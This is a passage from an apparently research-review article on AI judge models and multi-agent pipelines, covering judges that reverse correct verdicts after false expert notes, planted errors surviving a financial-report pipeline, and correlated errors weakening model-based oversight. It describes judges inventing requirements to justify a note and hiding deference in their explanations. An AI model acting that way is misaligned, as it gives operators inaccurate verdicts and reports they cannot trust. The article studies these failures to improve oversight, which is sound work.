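Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes, at 76.3%, but its accuracy fell to 47.0% when notes contradicted all its correct verdicts and none of its mistakes. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell only from 74.7% to 66.8%. Sonnet may have had an advantage on the last two datasets, where it had also produced the work under review and may have favoured it.

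Some verdicts would have changed even without the note. If a judge is right about a borderline item 60% of the time, the majority of three runs will be right 65% of the time, so about a third of such items that the judge first gets right would come out wrong in a second round. Liu and Gao abandoned a similar analysis when they found that neutral changes to the prompt changed verdicts about as often. Brown's team did not report a second round without the note, which would have measured this effect.

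In a weaker version of the note, the reviewer admitted to only skimming the run and thought the agent might not have finished. Judges reversed 11% of their correct verdicts on average after seeing this note, compared with 31% after seeing the expert's verdict in a matched test. Chance affects both figures, so it can't explain the 20-point gap between them.

### Two hundred migrated rows

In one database task, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a table. Without a note, the judge counted the new rows, checked their ID numbers and the fields that had to be empty, and compared several records with the originals. It passed the run with 99% confidence.

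This example used an even firmer note than the standard one, stating that an expert had verified that the agent had definitely not succeeded. The judge ran much the same checks and again found all 200 rows. It then recounted them to try to reconcile this with the expert's claim. In its final reasoning, it wrote that the database strongly indicated success, but added, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." It marked the run as failed with 70% confidence and listed the expert's claim among its evidence.

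Deferring to an expert after checking can be reasonable, because the expert may have noticed a requirement that the reviewer misunderstood. But a person in this position would probably ask the expert what was wrong. The judge had nobody to ask and had to answer yes or no. A pipeline could let it report instead that its evidence contradicts the earlier review.

This judge stated its reason. By contrast, in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges without tools favoured work labelled as human or expert but almost never mentioned the label when explaining their verdicts. An operator who reads only the explanations would therefore miss much of the deference.

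### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful reversals into three kinds.

| Kind | What the judge does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Investigates properly and reaches the right conclusion, then reverses it to match the note | Fails the migration after finding all 200 rows |
| Invented support | Makes up a fact or requirement that justifies the note | Confirms that nine files are in the right folders, then fails the run because the agent worked in a "backup" folder, which was in fact the folder under review |
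| Stopping early | Searches less thoroughly and stops at the first sign that the note is right | Accepts an analysis of 12 made-up employees without looking at the real table of about 300,000 |

Over-trust can be less obvious than in the migration example. In one web research task, the agent's answer named a Wikipedia page in a footnote but did not link to it. The judge accepted the footnote in all three runs without the note, but failed the answer for a missing link in all three runs with the note.

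To classify the reversals, the researchers gave three models the records of the judge's work with and without the note, along with the correct outcome. The models voted, and when all three disagreed, Opus 4.7 made the decision. Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's. (The paper gives the version of Opus in this analysis as 4.6 in some places and 4.7 in others.) The open-weight judges more often invented support or stopped early.

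These shares cover both ratings of qualities such as completeness and verdicts on whether the agent succeeded. For the success verdicts alone, pooled across the four judges, the models attributed 46% of reversals to over-trust and 33% to invented support. Three people then classified 97 of those reversals without seeing the models' labels. By majority, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to stopping early and only 9% to invented support.

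The human check therefore supports the main finding, and suggests that the models overreported fabrication. The three models' vote matched the human majority in 74% of cases, slightly less often than Opus alone (77%). DeepSeek-R1, one of the three, matched it in only 34%, about the same as random guessing.

If over-trust is the main problem, better tools won't solve it, because the judge already had the evidence it needed. Judges with tools can also mishandle their own findings when there is no note. *AJ-Bench* describes a judge that searched for a required file and correctly reported that the agent had never created it. Its verdict was still recorded as a pass, possibly because of a fault in the software that read the verdict.

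### Do longer investigations make it worse?

The two Claude judges deferred to the note more often when they had investigated for longer. The correlation between the number of turns and a harmful reversal was 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet, but −0.12 for Qwen and −0.27 for GPT-OSS, the two open-weight judges. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling the Claude judges to investigate more would not fix the problem.

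The correlations can't establish that investigating does harm, because the researchers observed how long each judge worked but did not control it. Harder items probably take more turns and leave more room for doubt, which would produce a positive correlation even if investigating did no harm. The note may also cause the extra work. In the migration example, the judge recounted the rows because its findings conflicted with the expert's claim.

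The open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone but might reflect the mix of datasets. Qwen deferred on 77% of the database items and 12% of the SWE-Bench ones, so its correlation partly depends on which dataset's items take more turns. All four correlations are also weak, and the largest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in whether a verdict changed.

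A better test would give the same judge the same items with randomly assigned limits on the number of turns. A test that takes less work would measure each item's difficulty by the number of turns a judge took without the note, then compare equally difficult items.

### What makes a note persuasive

To find out which features of the note mattered, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 which of seven or nine listed kinds of error each failed run contained. They then added notes asserting that the run contained the listed errors. The effect is the share of initially unmarked errors that Sonnet marked when given the note. If it marked two of twelve errors without the note and eight with it, the effect would be six out of ten, or 60%.

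| Feature | Version of the note | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| | States that someone flagged the errors and that they need verifying | 22% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | None | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
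| | Earlier judge model | 38% |
| Placement | In the system prompt, the judge's standing instructions | 77% |
| | In a user message after the record | 66% |
| | In one of the agent's turns, after the record | 43% |

The largest difference in effect is between a note stating that errors are present and one asking the judge to check for them. A pipeline could therefore reduce the influence of an earlier verdict by passing it on as a question. But Liu and Gao's best rewording, which also turned statements into claims to verify, worked much less well on new material. Repeating the note in several of the agent's turns did not increase its effect.

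An earlier model's verdict influenced the judge least of the sources tested, which is mildly reassuring for pipelines in which one model screens work for another. Sonnet still marked 38% of the remaining errors on the basis of that verdict. The note citing the earlier model was also worded differently from the others ("previously identified" instead of "pre-tagged"), so the source may not explain the whole difference. These figures measure how much the judge's answers changed. They don't measure how many mistakes it made, because nobody had established which errors each run contained.

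Even a bare score can influence a judge model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges without tools on 20 texts, scored from 0 to 5. Some prompts labelled the text a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. With these prompts, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. In a separate test on company data, wrong earlier labels overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

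### When the note is right

The notes also contradicted the judges' wrong verdicts, and in those cases the notes were right. After reading them, Opus corrected 65% of its wrong verdicts and Sonnet corrected 33%. Across all items, Opus gave up 38% of its right verdicts and Sonnet gave up 11%. Both judges were therefore more likely to accept a correct note than a false one.

Whether a judge should see such notes depends on how often the notes are right. If a reviewer's errors are independent of the judge's, and notes that agree with the judge change nothing, these rates imply that Opus would gain from notes that are right more than about 66% of the time, and Sonnet from notes that are right more than about 49% of the time. Notes that are right 90% of the time would raise Opus's accuracy from 76% to about 87% and Sonnet's from 75% to about 81%. Opus, the more deferential judge, would gain more,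 but both would still be less accurate than the notes alone.

Some of the corrections came from the judge doing better work. About a third involved a new check. In one task, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge from seeing the list. Without the note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the answer. With the note, it found an archived copy, saw the film was missing, and failed the answer. In another 38% of the corrections, the judge reinterpreted evidence it already had, and in 29% it simply followed a note that happened to be right.

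Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Sonnet 4.6:

| Remedy | Right verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Page of advice on judging, based on the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| Citing specific evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second model call that overturns a "fail" without a specific observed fault | 16% | 29% |

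The one-line instruction prevented the most harm but also removed more than half of the corrections. Sonnet alone is right about three quarters of the time, so the instruction would improve its overall accuracy only if more than about 32% of the notes were wrong. Like the prompts that Hussain and Nielbo tested, it makes the model less willing to change its verdict in either direction. Both the instruction and the page of advice warn specifically about earlier reviews, so they would probably help less with other kinds of misleading context.

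In a test on one model and task, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that neither a warning to disregard earlier scores nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the shift in the judge's scores. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of a pipeline that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, cites similar failures as a reason to change the pipeline's structure instead of the prompt. For example, the judge could give its verdict without seeing the earlier review, and the pipeline could send any disagreement to a person. The judge would then be independent of the reviewer, and the earlier review could still help reveal a mistake.

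### Why the source mattered here

The source of the note clearly affected Sonnet, whereas Gong's downstream models followed wrong drafts about equally often under every label. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because none of Gong's labels claimed any expertise. The largest differences in Brown's results involve the two extremes, the expert and the earlier model. Attributing the note to a "reviewer" instead of no one added only about seven points.

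*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also found that models changed their answers more when the same earlier answer came from human experts than when it came from friends or other models.

The content of the messages may also matter, although this is conjecture. Gong's drafts contained reasoning that the downstream model could assess, so the label added little. Brown's notes gave no reasons, so the judge had to weigh them mostly by source and tone. The two studies also used different models and different measures, and counting extra errors on a list can reveal small shifts that would not change a final answer. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same model expert and non-expert labels, with and without supporting reasoning.

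### False condemnation and false approval

On four of the five datasets, judges gave up more correct verdicts when the note falsely claimed failure than when it falsely claimed success.

| Dataset | Right verdicts lost when the note claimed failure | Right verdicts lost when the note claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| File management | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
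| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

Code auditors showed the reverse pattern, with false assurances doing more damage than false alarms. The exception in the table, SWE-Bench Verified, also consists of bug fixes, so the two studies agree on the most similar material. Their baselines also differed, since the code auditors' false assurance replaced a true warning, whereas Brown's judges had no note at baseline.

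Caution may partly explain the judges' behavior, but it can't explain both results, because a cautious security auditor would take alarms more seriously than assurances. Some evidence for caution comes from Wang (2026), *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, which had nine models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude, estimate items such as a company's likely bad debts. Someone then disputed each estimate without giving new evidence. The models gave way mostly to a colleague of the auditor, and mostly towards the more conservative figure. None gave way significantly when the client's finance chief asked for a lower estimate.

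A better explanation, though still conjecture, is that some claims take more work to refute than others. A judge can refute "the agent met all the requirements" by finding one that it missed. To refute "the agent left some requirements unmet", the judge has to confirm that every requirement was met, because the note does not identify which ones supposedly failed. For a code auditor, by contrast, a false assurance is harder to refute than a false alarm. In both studies, the claim that was harder to refute usually did more damage.

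SWE-Bench Verified may fit this too, since a run of passing tests is evidence against most of a vague claim of failure at once. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a judge finds it hard to dismiss a passing test, but they say the models may have seen this well-known benchmark in training.

Deepseek-chat's results count against this explanation, because the model rejected both kinds of false note almost equally often when asked to check them. A direct test would have the false expert name one particular requirement as unmet. If the explanation is right, judges should reject that note more often than the vague one, because they could refute it with a single check.

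## A wrong figure passed through four agents

The judges and code auditors described above could inspect the work they were assessing. In a longer pipeline, a later agent may see only what the previous agent wrote, so a wrong number can pass through several stages without any agent seeing the document that would reveal the error. In a workshop paper, *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong numbers in such a pipeline and recorded how many reached the final report.

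The pipeline has four agents that write a short financial report on a company. A researcher, the only agent that works from the company's official filings, extracts figures from them, and an analyst uses those figures to calculate growth rates and ratios. A writer then turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the text for internal consistency. The 140 questions came from FinanceBench, a benchmark for which experts had taken the right answers from real filings. After the researcher finished, a program changed two or three numbers per question, moving amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

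### From $63.1 billion to an approved conclusion

To illustrate the problem, Singh and Pawar use Boeing's cost of goods sold, the direct cost of making its products. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's output gives $71.2 billion.

| Agent | What it writes | What a reader would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion | The filing |
| Analyst | Costs rose 8.3% from the previous year | The filing, the previous year's figure and the calculation |
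| Writer | "Boeing faced significant cost headwinds", which it links to supply chain disruption | All of that, plus evidence about the cause |
| Reviewer | "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning" | Everything behind the report |

A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the previous year. With the true figure, costs would have fallen by 4%. The writer has explained a rise that didn't happen, and anyone who corrects only the $71.2 billion will leave the growth rate and the explanation wrong.

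### What a checker can still find

The researchers ran two checkers on the output of every stage. One was GPT-4o, which had no documents and was told to flag suspicious claims. The other was a program that compared the numbers in the text with reference values.

| Output of | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
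| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both checkers' performance fell the most when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. A reader can check a raw figure against one line of a filing, but has to work backwards to check a growth rate. A phrase like "cost headwinds" contains no number to check.

A checker without documents can only judge whether a number is plausible. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's output to four other models, which found between 51% and 87% of the errors. The models found 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages, which often looked odd, but only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. A manufacturer of Boeing's size could easily have costs of either $63 billion or $71 billion. These rates don't account for false alarms, so a model that flagged every number would score 100%.

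Some of the decline occurred simply because many planted numbers dropped out of the text. In a separate run with no checks, 92.2% of them were still in the analyst's output, but only 65.9% were in the writer's and 60.7% in the final report. The program's detection rate fell similarly. The two runs used different models, so the comparison is rough, but the program may have been finding most of the errors that remained. Singh and Pawar count 23.7% of the errors as surviving undetected in the final output, but some of those had probably disappeared from it.

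The researchers measured survival by looking for the planted number, so a report that dropped the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% rise based on it would apparently count as free of the error.

### Gates at every handoff

The main experiment ran the agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three versions of the pipeline. One had no checks, one had a check after the reviewer, and one had a gate at each of the three handoffs. Each gate was a program that compared the numbers with reference values, marked the wrong ones, and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected figures. The three gates together added about 0.9 seconds.

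| | No check | Final check | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Planted errors replaced by the right figure | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality rating out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates cut the number of surviving errors from 210 to 56, a difference far too large to be chance. The final check could detect an error, but no agent came after it to make a correction, so the reports it checked should have differed from the unchecked ones only by random variation. That variation probably explains the 2.3-point difference between them.

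Singh and Pawar nevertheless conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether a pipeline has one. To test this, they would have to let the final check send the report back. In the first experiment, the program found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output, so a final check that could return the report might remove a good share of them. Fixing the Boeing report at that stage would still take more work than fixing it earlier, because the writer would have to redo the growth rate and the explanation as well as the figure.

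The quality ratings have the same problem. The paper reports that the gates lowered ratings by 0.51 points compared with the final check. Compared with no check, the drop is 0.23 points, which is less than the 0.28-point gap between two versions that should have been equal. The evaluator also had no access to the true figures, so it could not give credit for accuracy. The gates did leave some reports incomplete. In 87 of the 266 cases they caught, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one never replaced it.

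A working pipeline may also lack the reference values that made these gates so precise. In the detection experiment, the program's references included the benchmark's answers and the researcher's text from before the errors were added. No company has a copy of its own extraction that it knows to be free of errors. A company could instead have a program search the filing for each number, as the court assistant in Los Angeles searches the case file for each quotation. That would catch an invented figure, but not last year's cost presented as this year's. It would also flag correct growth rates, which the filing may not contain.

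The planted errors were also fairly large. Singh and Pawar did not test errors under 5%, and the gates accepted any number within 2% of a reference value. The misread invoice at the start, €13,400 for €18,400, is off by 27%, which is within the tested range.

### Multiplying the escape rates

The first gate missed 24.6% of the planted errors, the second 48.3% and the third 89.3%. Singh and Pawar treat the pipeline as a Markov process, in which an error's chance of escaping the next gate depends only on the stage it has reached. The chance of escaping all three is then the product of the three rates:

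0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

This predicts that about 37 of the 346 errors will pass every gate. But in the paper's table, at least one gate caught 266 errors (76.9%), which leaves 80 (23.1%) that passed every gate. The first gate missed 85 errors, and the other two together caught only five of those.

Multiplying the gates' miss rates is valid only if an error that gets past one gate is no more likely to get past the next. Suppose a gate can't read 25 of 100 wrong numbers because of how the agent has written them. For three such gates, multiplying predicts that 1.6% of the errors get through, but 25% do because all three gates miss the same numbers. Singh and Pawar used the same program for all three gates, and they mention rounding, reformatting and changes of unit as reasons for misses. They also use the formula to predict that 8% to 12% of errors would survive in a six-agent pipeline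 with gates, which is probably too low.

(Fewer errors survived to the final report than passed the gates, 56 against 80, because at least 24 of the uncaught ones dropped out as the agents rewrote the text.)

The escape rates are also shares of all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text when a gate checked it. The next table shows the rates recalculated on the assumption that a gate catches only errors still in the text.

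| Gate after | Errors still in the text | Caught, as a share of all errors | Caught, as a share of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

The second gate caught almost as large a share of the errors that reached it as the first did. The third caught a smaller share, but its escape rate of 89.3% makes it look much worse than it was, because about five in six of the errors counted as missed never reached it.

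The second gate had so many errors to catch because the analyst often kept figures that the first gate had marked as wrong. The first gate missed only 85 errors, but 243 were still in the text after the analyst finished, so the analyst must have repeated at least 158 figures it had been told to correct.

Some of those repetitions may have been harmless, because a search for $71.2 billion also finds a sentence such as "the earlier figure of $71.2 billion is wrong". Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew an earlier claim about travel-planning agents over a similar problem. The first version of the paper concluded that errors spread when agents read each other's messages, but its judge model may have counted agents that were only reporting a teammate's mistake. Rodrigues then had three judge models label saved outputs from a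 later version of the experiment. Of 50 outputs by agents that had seen a teammate's wrong destination, 49 attributed it to someone else, one gave the right destination, and none adopted the wrong one. These agents had instructions to flag discrepancies, and no person has yet checked the labels.

If the analyst used some of the marked numbers, the second gate provided another chance to remove them. Between the analyst's output and the writer's, the share of errors still in the text fell from 70.2% to 24.6% with gates, and from 92.2% to 65.9% without. Singh and Pawar advise that the first gate is worth more than the other two combined, but they base this on how many errors each gate detected, not how many it removed. Testing a version with only the first gate would show whether the others are needed. As the next improvement, Singh and Pawar suggest having a gate put the right figure into the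 text instead of leaving a note.

### Unable to check, but not unable to doubt

The reviewer approved reports with wrong figures, but its job was to check internal consistency, and neither it, the writer nor the analyst had the filings. Singh and Pawar describe every agent as trusting its predecessor completely, but an agent with no other evidence has little choice. The 60.7% survival rate therefore measures how often wrong figures survive when downstream agents aren't given the evidence, not how readily models defer. The downstream models that Gong and colleagues tested, by contrast, had enough evidence to correct a wrong message.

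The reviewer could still have flagged doubtful claims. GPT-4o, which also lacked the filings, found 50.9% of the errors in the reviewer's output when told to look for suspicious claims. A reviewer that flagged a figure could request its source even if it could not correct the figure, but this pipeline gave agents no way to make such a request.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared the two situations more directly. They planted factual errors in HotpotQA questions and gave the questions to groups of agents built on three Qwen models. The agents were arranged in six ways, including a sequence, a debate and a vote. In one version, every agent that read the shared input got the error, while in the other only one agent did.

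Averaged over the six arrangements, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when the agents shared the error, and by about two to four points when only one agent had it. Part of the gap arises because the shared error misinformed more agents. But when only one agent had the error, the others also had a correct copy to work from, and they seem to have used it.

### Chains whose later agents can work out the answer

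Later agents have the best chance of correcting a mistake when they can redo the task. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studied chains of three agents answering multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor answers after seeing the proposal, and a critic gives the final answer after seeing both. All three see the question. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in eight combinations. The table shows five of these combinations on AGIEval, a collection of standardised test questions, and LogiQA, a logic benchmark.

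| Planner, executor, critic | AGIEval: planner wrong, final answer wrong | LogiQA: planner wrong, final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in all three roles | 40.5%, 22.8% | 28.6%, 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 40.5%, 9.1% | 28.6%, 19.4% |
| Claude in all three roles | 13.4%, 10.3% | 22.0%, 20.5% |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 7.4%, 7.6% | 15.2%, 16.3% |
| Gemini in all three roles | 7.4%, 6.5% | 15.2%, 14.8% |

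Each planner's figure is an average over every chain that began with that model, so the comparisons are approximate. The approximation may explain some of the all-GPT-4o chain's improvement on AGIEval, since the same chain corrected nothing overall on LogiQA.

The later stages made the largest difference when they were stronger than the planner. When GPT-4o went first and Gemini last, the chain got 9.1% of the AGIEval questions wrong, close to the 7.6% that Gemini got wrong on its own. Gemini was probably answering the questions itself more than repairing GPT-4o's reasoning. When Gemini went first, the later stages changed very little.

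Claude, the best executor, corrected roughly half of the wrong proposals it received, although Barrak reports its repair rate as 10%. That rate matches 79 repairs in 789 AGIEval questions, including all those the planner had got right. Claude would have received only about 161 wrong proposals in those chains.

Barrak also compared these chains with simpler ones that passed answers along without a structured format. On PythonIO, a set of programming questions, Gemini answered 99.2% correctly alone and GPT-4o 69.3%. A simple chain of Gemini, Gemini and GPT-4o scored only 71.7%, so GPT-4o seems to have replaced many right answers with its own wrong ones. With the structured format, the same chain scored 98.4% because GPT-4o deferred more to Gemini's answers.

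Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors can also decrease along a chain. Each agent received the original prompt and everything written before it. Over three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but a separate accuracy score also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents may have removed doubtful claims more often than they corrected them, and removed some true claims as well.

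Real tasks often start from files, which a program may misread. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) corrupted the tables, text, images and audio that agents extracted from attachments in 32 research tasks. They compared each corrupted run with a clean one, for a total of 614 pairs.

| Steps the agents took | Same result as the clean run | Different result |
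|---|---|---|
| Much the same | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Changed | 40.3% | 39.9% |

The agents therefore reached the same result as in the clean run about 45% of the time, usually after a detour. This is not quite a recovery rate, because the clean run's result was not always correct. In one run, symbols had appeared in a spreadsheet's number columns. The agents took nine steps instead of three, including extra calculations and fact-checking, and got the same answer as in the clean run. In another run, where an image had a watermark, the agents took their usual steps but left some items off a list.

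Visible damage gives the agents a reason to look again, but a plausible wrong value such as the $71.2 billion does not. Silent failures like this one are also hard for an operator to notice, because common safeguards check for failed tools, repeated attempts and high costs. The typical silent failure cost the same as a clean run, whereas a successful detour typically cost 1.5 times as much.

### Do early errors matter most?

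The evidence for the importance of early errors is weaker than the agreement among Singh and Pawar, Barrak, and Mazhar's team suggests. Singh and Pawar planted every error after the first stage, so they can't compare early errors with late ones. Barrak attributes each wrong final answer to the earliest stage whose mistake was never repaired, so if a question is too hard for all three models, the error is automatically attributed to the planner. The best support comes from Barrak's comparison of chains with good and bad planners, but even there a strong model at the end made up for most of a weak start.

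The studies disagree much more about how often later stages correct an early error. Claude corrected about half of the wrong proposals it received, the agents working from damaged files returned to their original result in 45% of runs, and a chain of identical GPT-4o agents corrected nothing overall on LogiQA. Later agents did well only when they had a clean source or were better at the task than the agent before them.

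### Where to put a gate

A check is most useful just before an agent turns a fact into something harder to verify. In the financial pipeline, that point is between the researcher and the analyst, when a correction changes only one number and no agent has yet written an explanation for it. This argument doesn't depend on Singh and Pawar's escape rates, and it applies equally to branching pipelines and to agents that save facts for later use. Singh and Pawar recommend a gate wherever an agent combines parallel results and another before an agent writes to long-term memory.

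A company could also pass the evidence along with the figure so that later agents can check it. Singh and Pawar suggest attaching citations or using structured data fields, but tested neither. Yu and colleagues found that giving retrieved passages to one selected agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points compared with giving none, and used 16% more tokens (the units of text that models process). Giving the passages to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens. Compared with giving them to one agent, it raised accuracy by two points for one of the two newer models and lowered it by four for the other. None of the inputs contained planted errors, so the experiment shows that evidence improves answers but not that it stops an error from spreading.

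To choose that agent, Yu and colleagues used a model of how errors travel. It measures how strongly each agent's output changes when its input changes, then multiplies these responses along each path. For example, if each of three agents passes on half of a change, an eighth of it reaches the end. The same kind of multiplication failed for the gates, but the researchers tested this model on new questions. It ranked conditions fairly well by how much an error affected the final output, with an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a model that ignored the steps in between. It was only slightly better than that model at predicting the size of the effect.

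Another approach is to check only the runs that look risky. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) uses the messages each agent sends and receives to estimate the risk that the agent is wrong, allowing for agents that correct an error as well as those that pass it on. In sequential chains of small Qwen models, the average chance that a wrong final answer got a higher risk estimate than a right one rose from 0.631 to 0.655 when risk was carried forward from earlier steps. Guessing would give 0.5. These estimates could help a person decide which reports to read first, but they are too weak to show which can be skipped.

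Singh and Pawar expect the same problem in medical and legal pipelines. They may well be right, but the quick remedy probably won't carry over. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that programs can verify software quickly, while checking legal work takes a qualified reader.

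## Models that make the same mistakes and follow one another

A second model can fail to catch the first model's error without deferring to the first model. If both misread the same smudged invoice as €13,400, the second will confirm the wrong figure even if it never saw the first model's output.

In the earlier example with 100 items, the upstream model and the reviewer were both wrong on only three. The table compares that case with one in which they still score 85 and 80 but are both wrong on ten.

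| Who is right alone | Both wrong on 3 | Both wrong on 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 68 | 75 |
| Only the model | 17 | 10 |
| Only the reviewer | 12 | 5 |
| Neither | 3 | 10 |
| **Best possible score** | **97** | **90** |

The reviewer can now catch at most five of the 15 upstream errors, down from 12, although it is just as accurate and does not defer to the upstream output.

Reid and colleagues distinguish false consensus caused by shared mistakes from conformity, in which agents move towards what other agents have said. A list of approvals looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Hiding the first model's answer from the second stops the second from following it, but does not prevent a mistake that both would make anyway.

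### How much errors overlap

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are their error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

shared errors = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

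In the example, the two models have error rates of 15% and 20%. If their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 3% of items. A correlation of about 0.49 raises that to 10%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard, with 349 models, and 60% of the time on the other, with 71 models. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced 13% and 33% agreement. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

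These percentages matter for a pipeline that checks for disagreement, though they don't show how often both models are wrong. If 60% of the ten shared failures in the example were identical, six would look like agreement. The other four would appear as disagreements, giving a person a reason to check them.

Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers by comparing them with their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favoured similar models even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of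 the test (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this trend. A strong model makes few mistakes on easy questions, so a larger share of the answers marked as errors may be on questions where the key is wrong. When two models both answer such a question correctly, they are counted as making the same mistake.

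In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judge models from seven developers decided how pairs of sentences were logically related. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they carry as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and adding more judges like them could never bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent judges would all have failed on fewer than one. Their majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best judge alone.

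When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so their agreement is useful evidence, though much weaker than agreement among nine independent judges would be. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed about many of the questions, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been defensible readings.

Models' errors can overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

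Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that all the models in a panel will be wrong together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more often than a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted. The gap remained when the panel had only one model from each developer.

### Separating following from shared tastes

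An experimenter can test whether a model follows others in the same way as at a single handoff, by comparing its answers when it can and cannot see theirs. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly defines conformity as an agent adopting the majority's view more often than it would from its own evidence.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) applied this comparison to whole populations in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents worked without knowing what others had chosen, while 16 groups of 720 agents saw a running count of recommendations. Half of these 16 groups also saw the titles ranked by that count. The study used 168,480 agents in total.

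If agents agree only because they share tastes, the same songs should win in every group. If they follow one another, the winners should be early favourites and should differ from group to group. Without counts, two random halves of the same population recommended almost the same mix of songs. With counts, the groups diverged for all 13 models. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the group without counts did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when titles were in random order and for all 13 when they were ranked.

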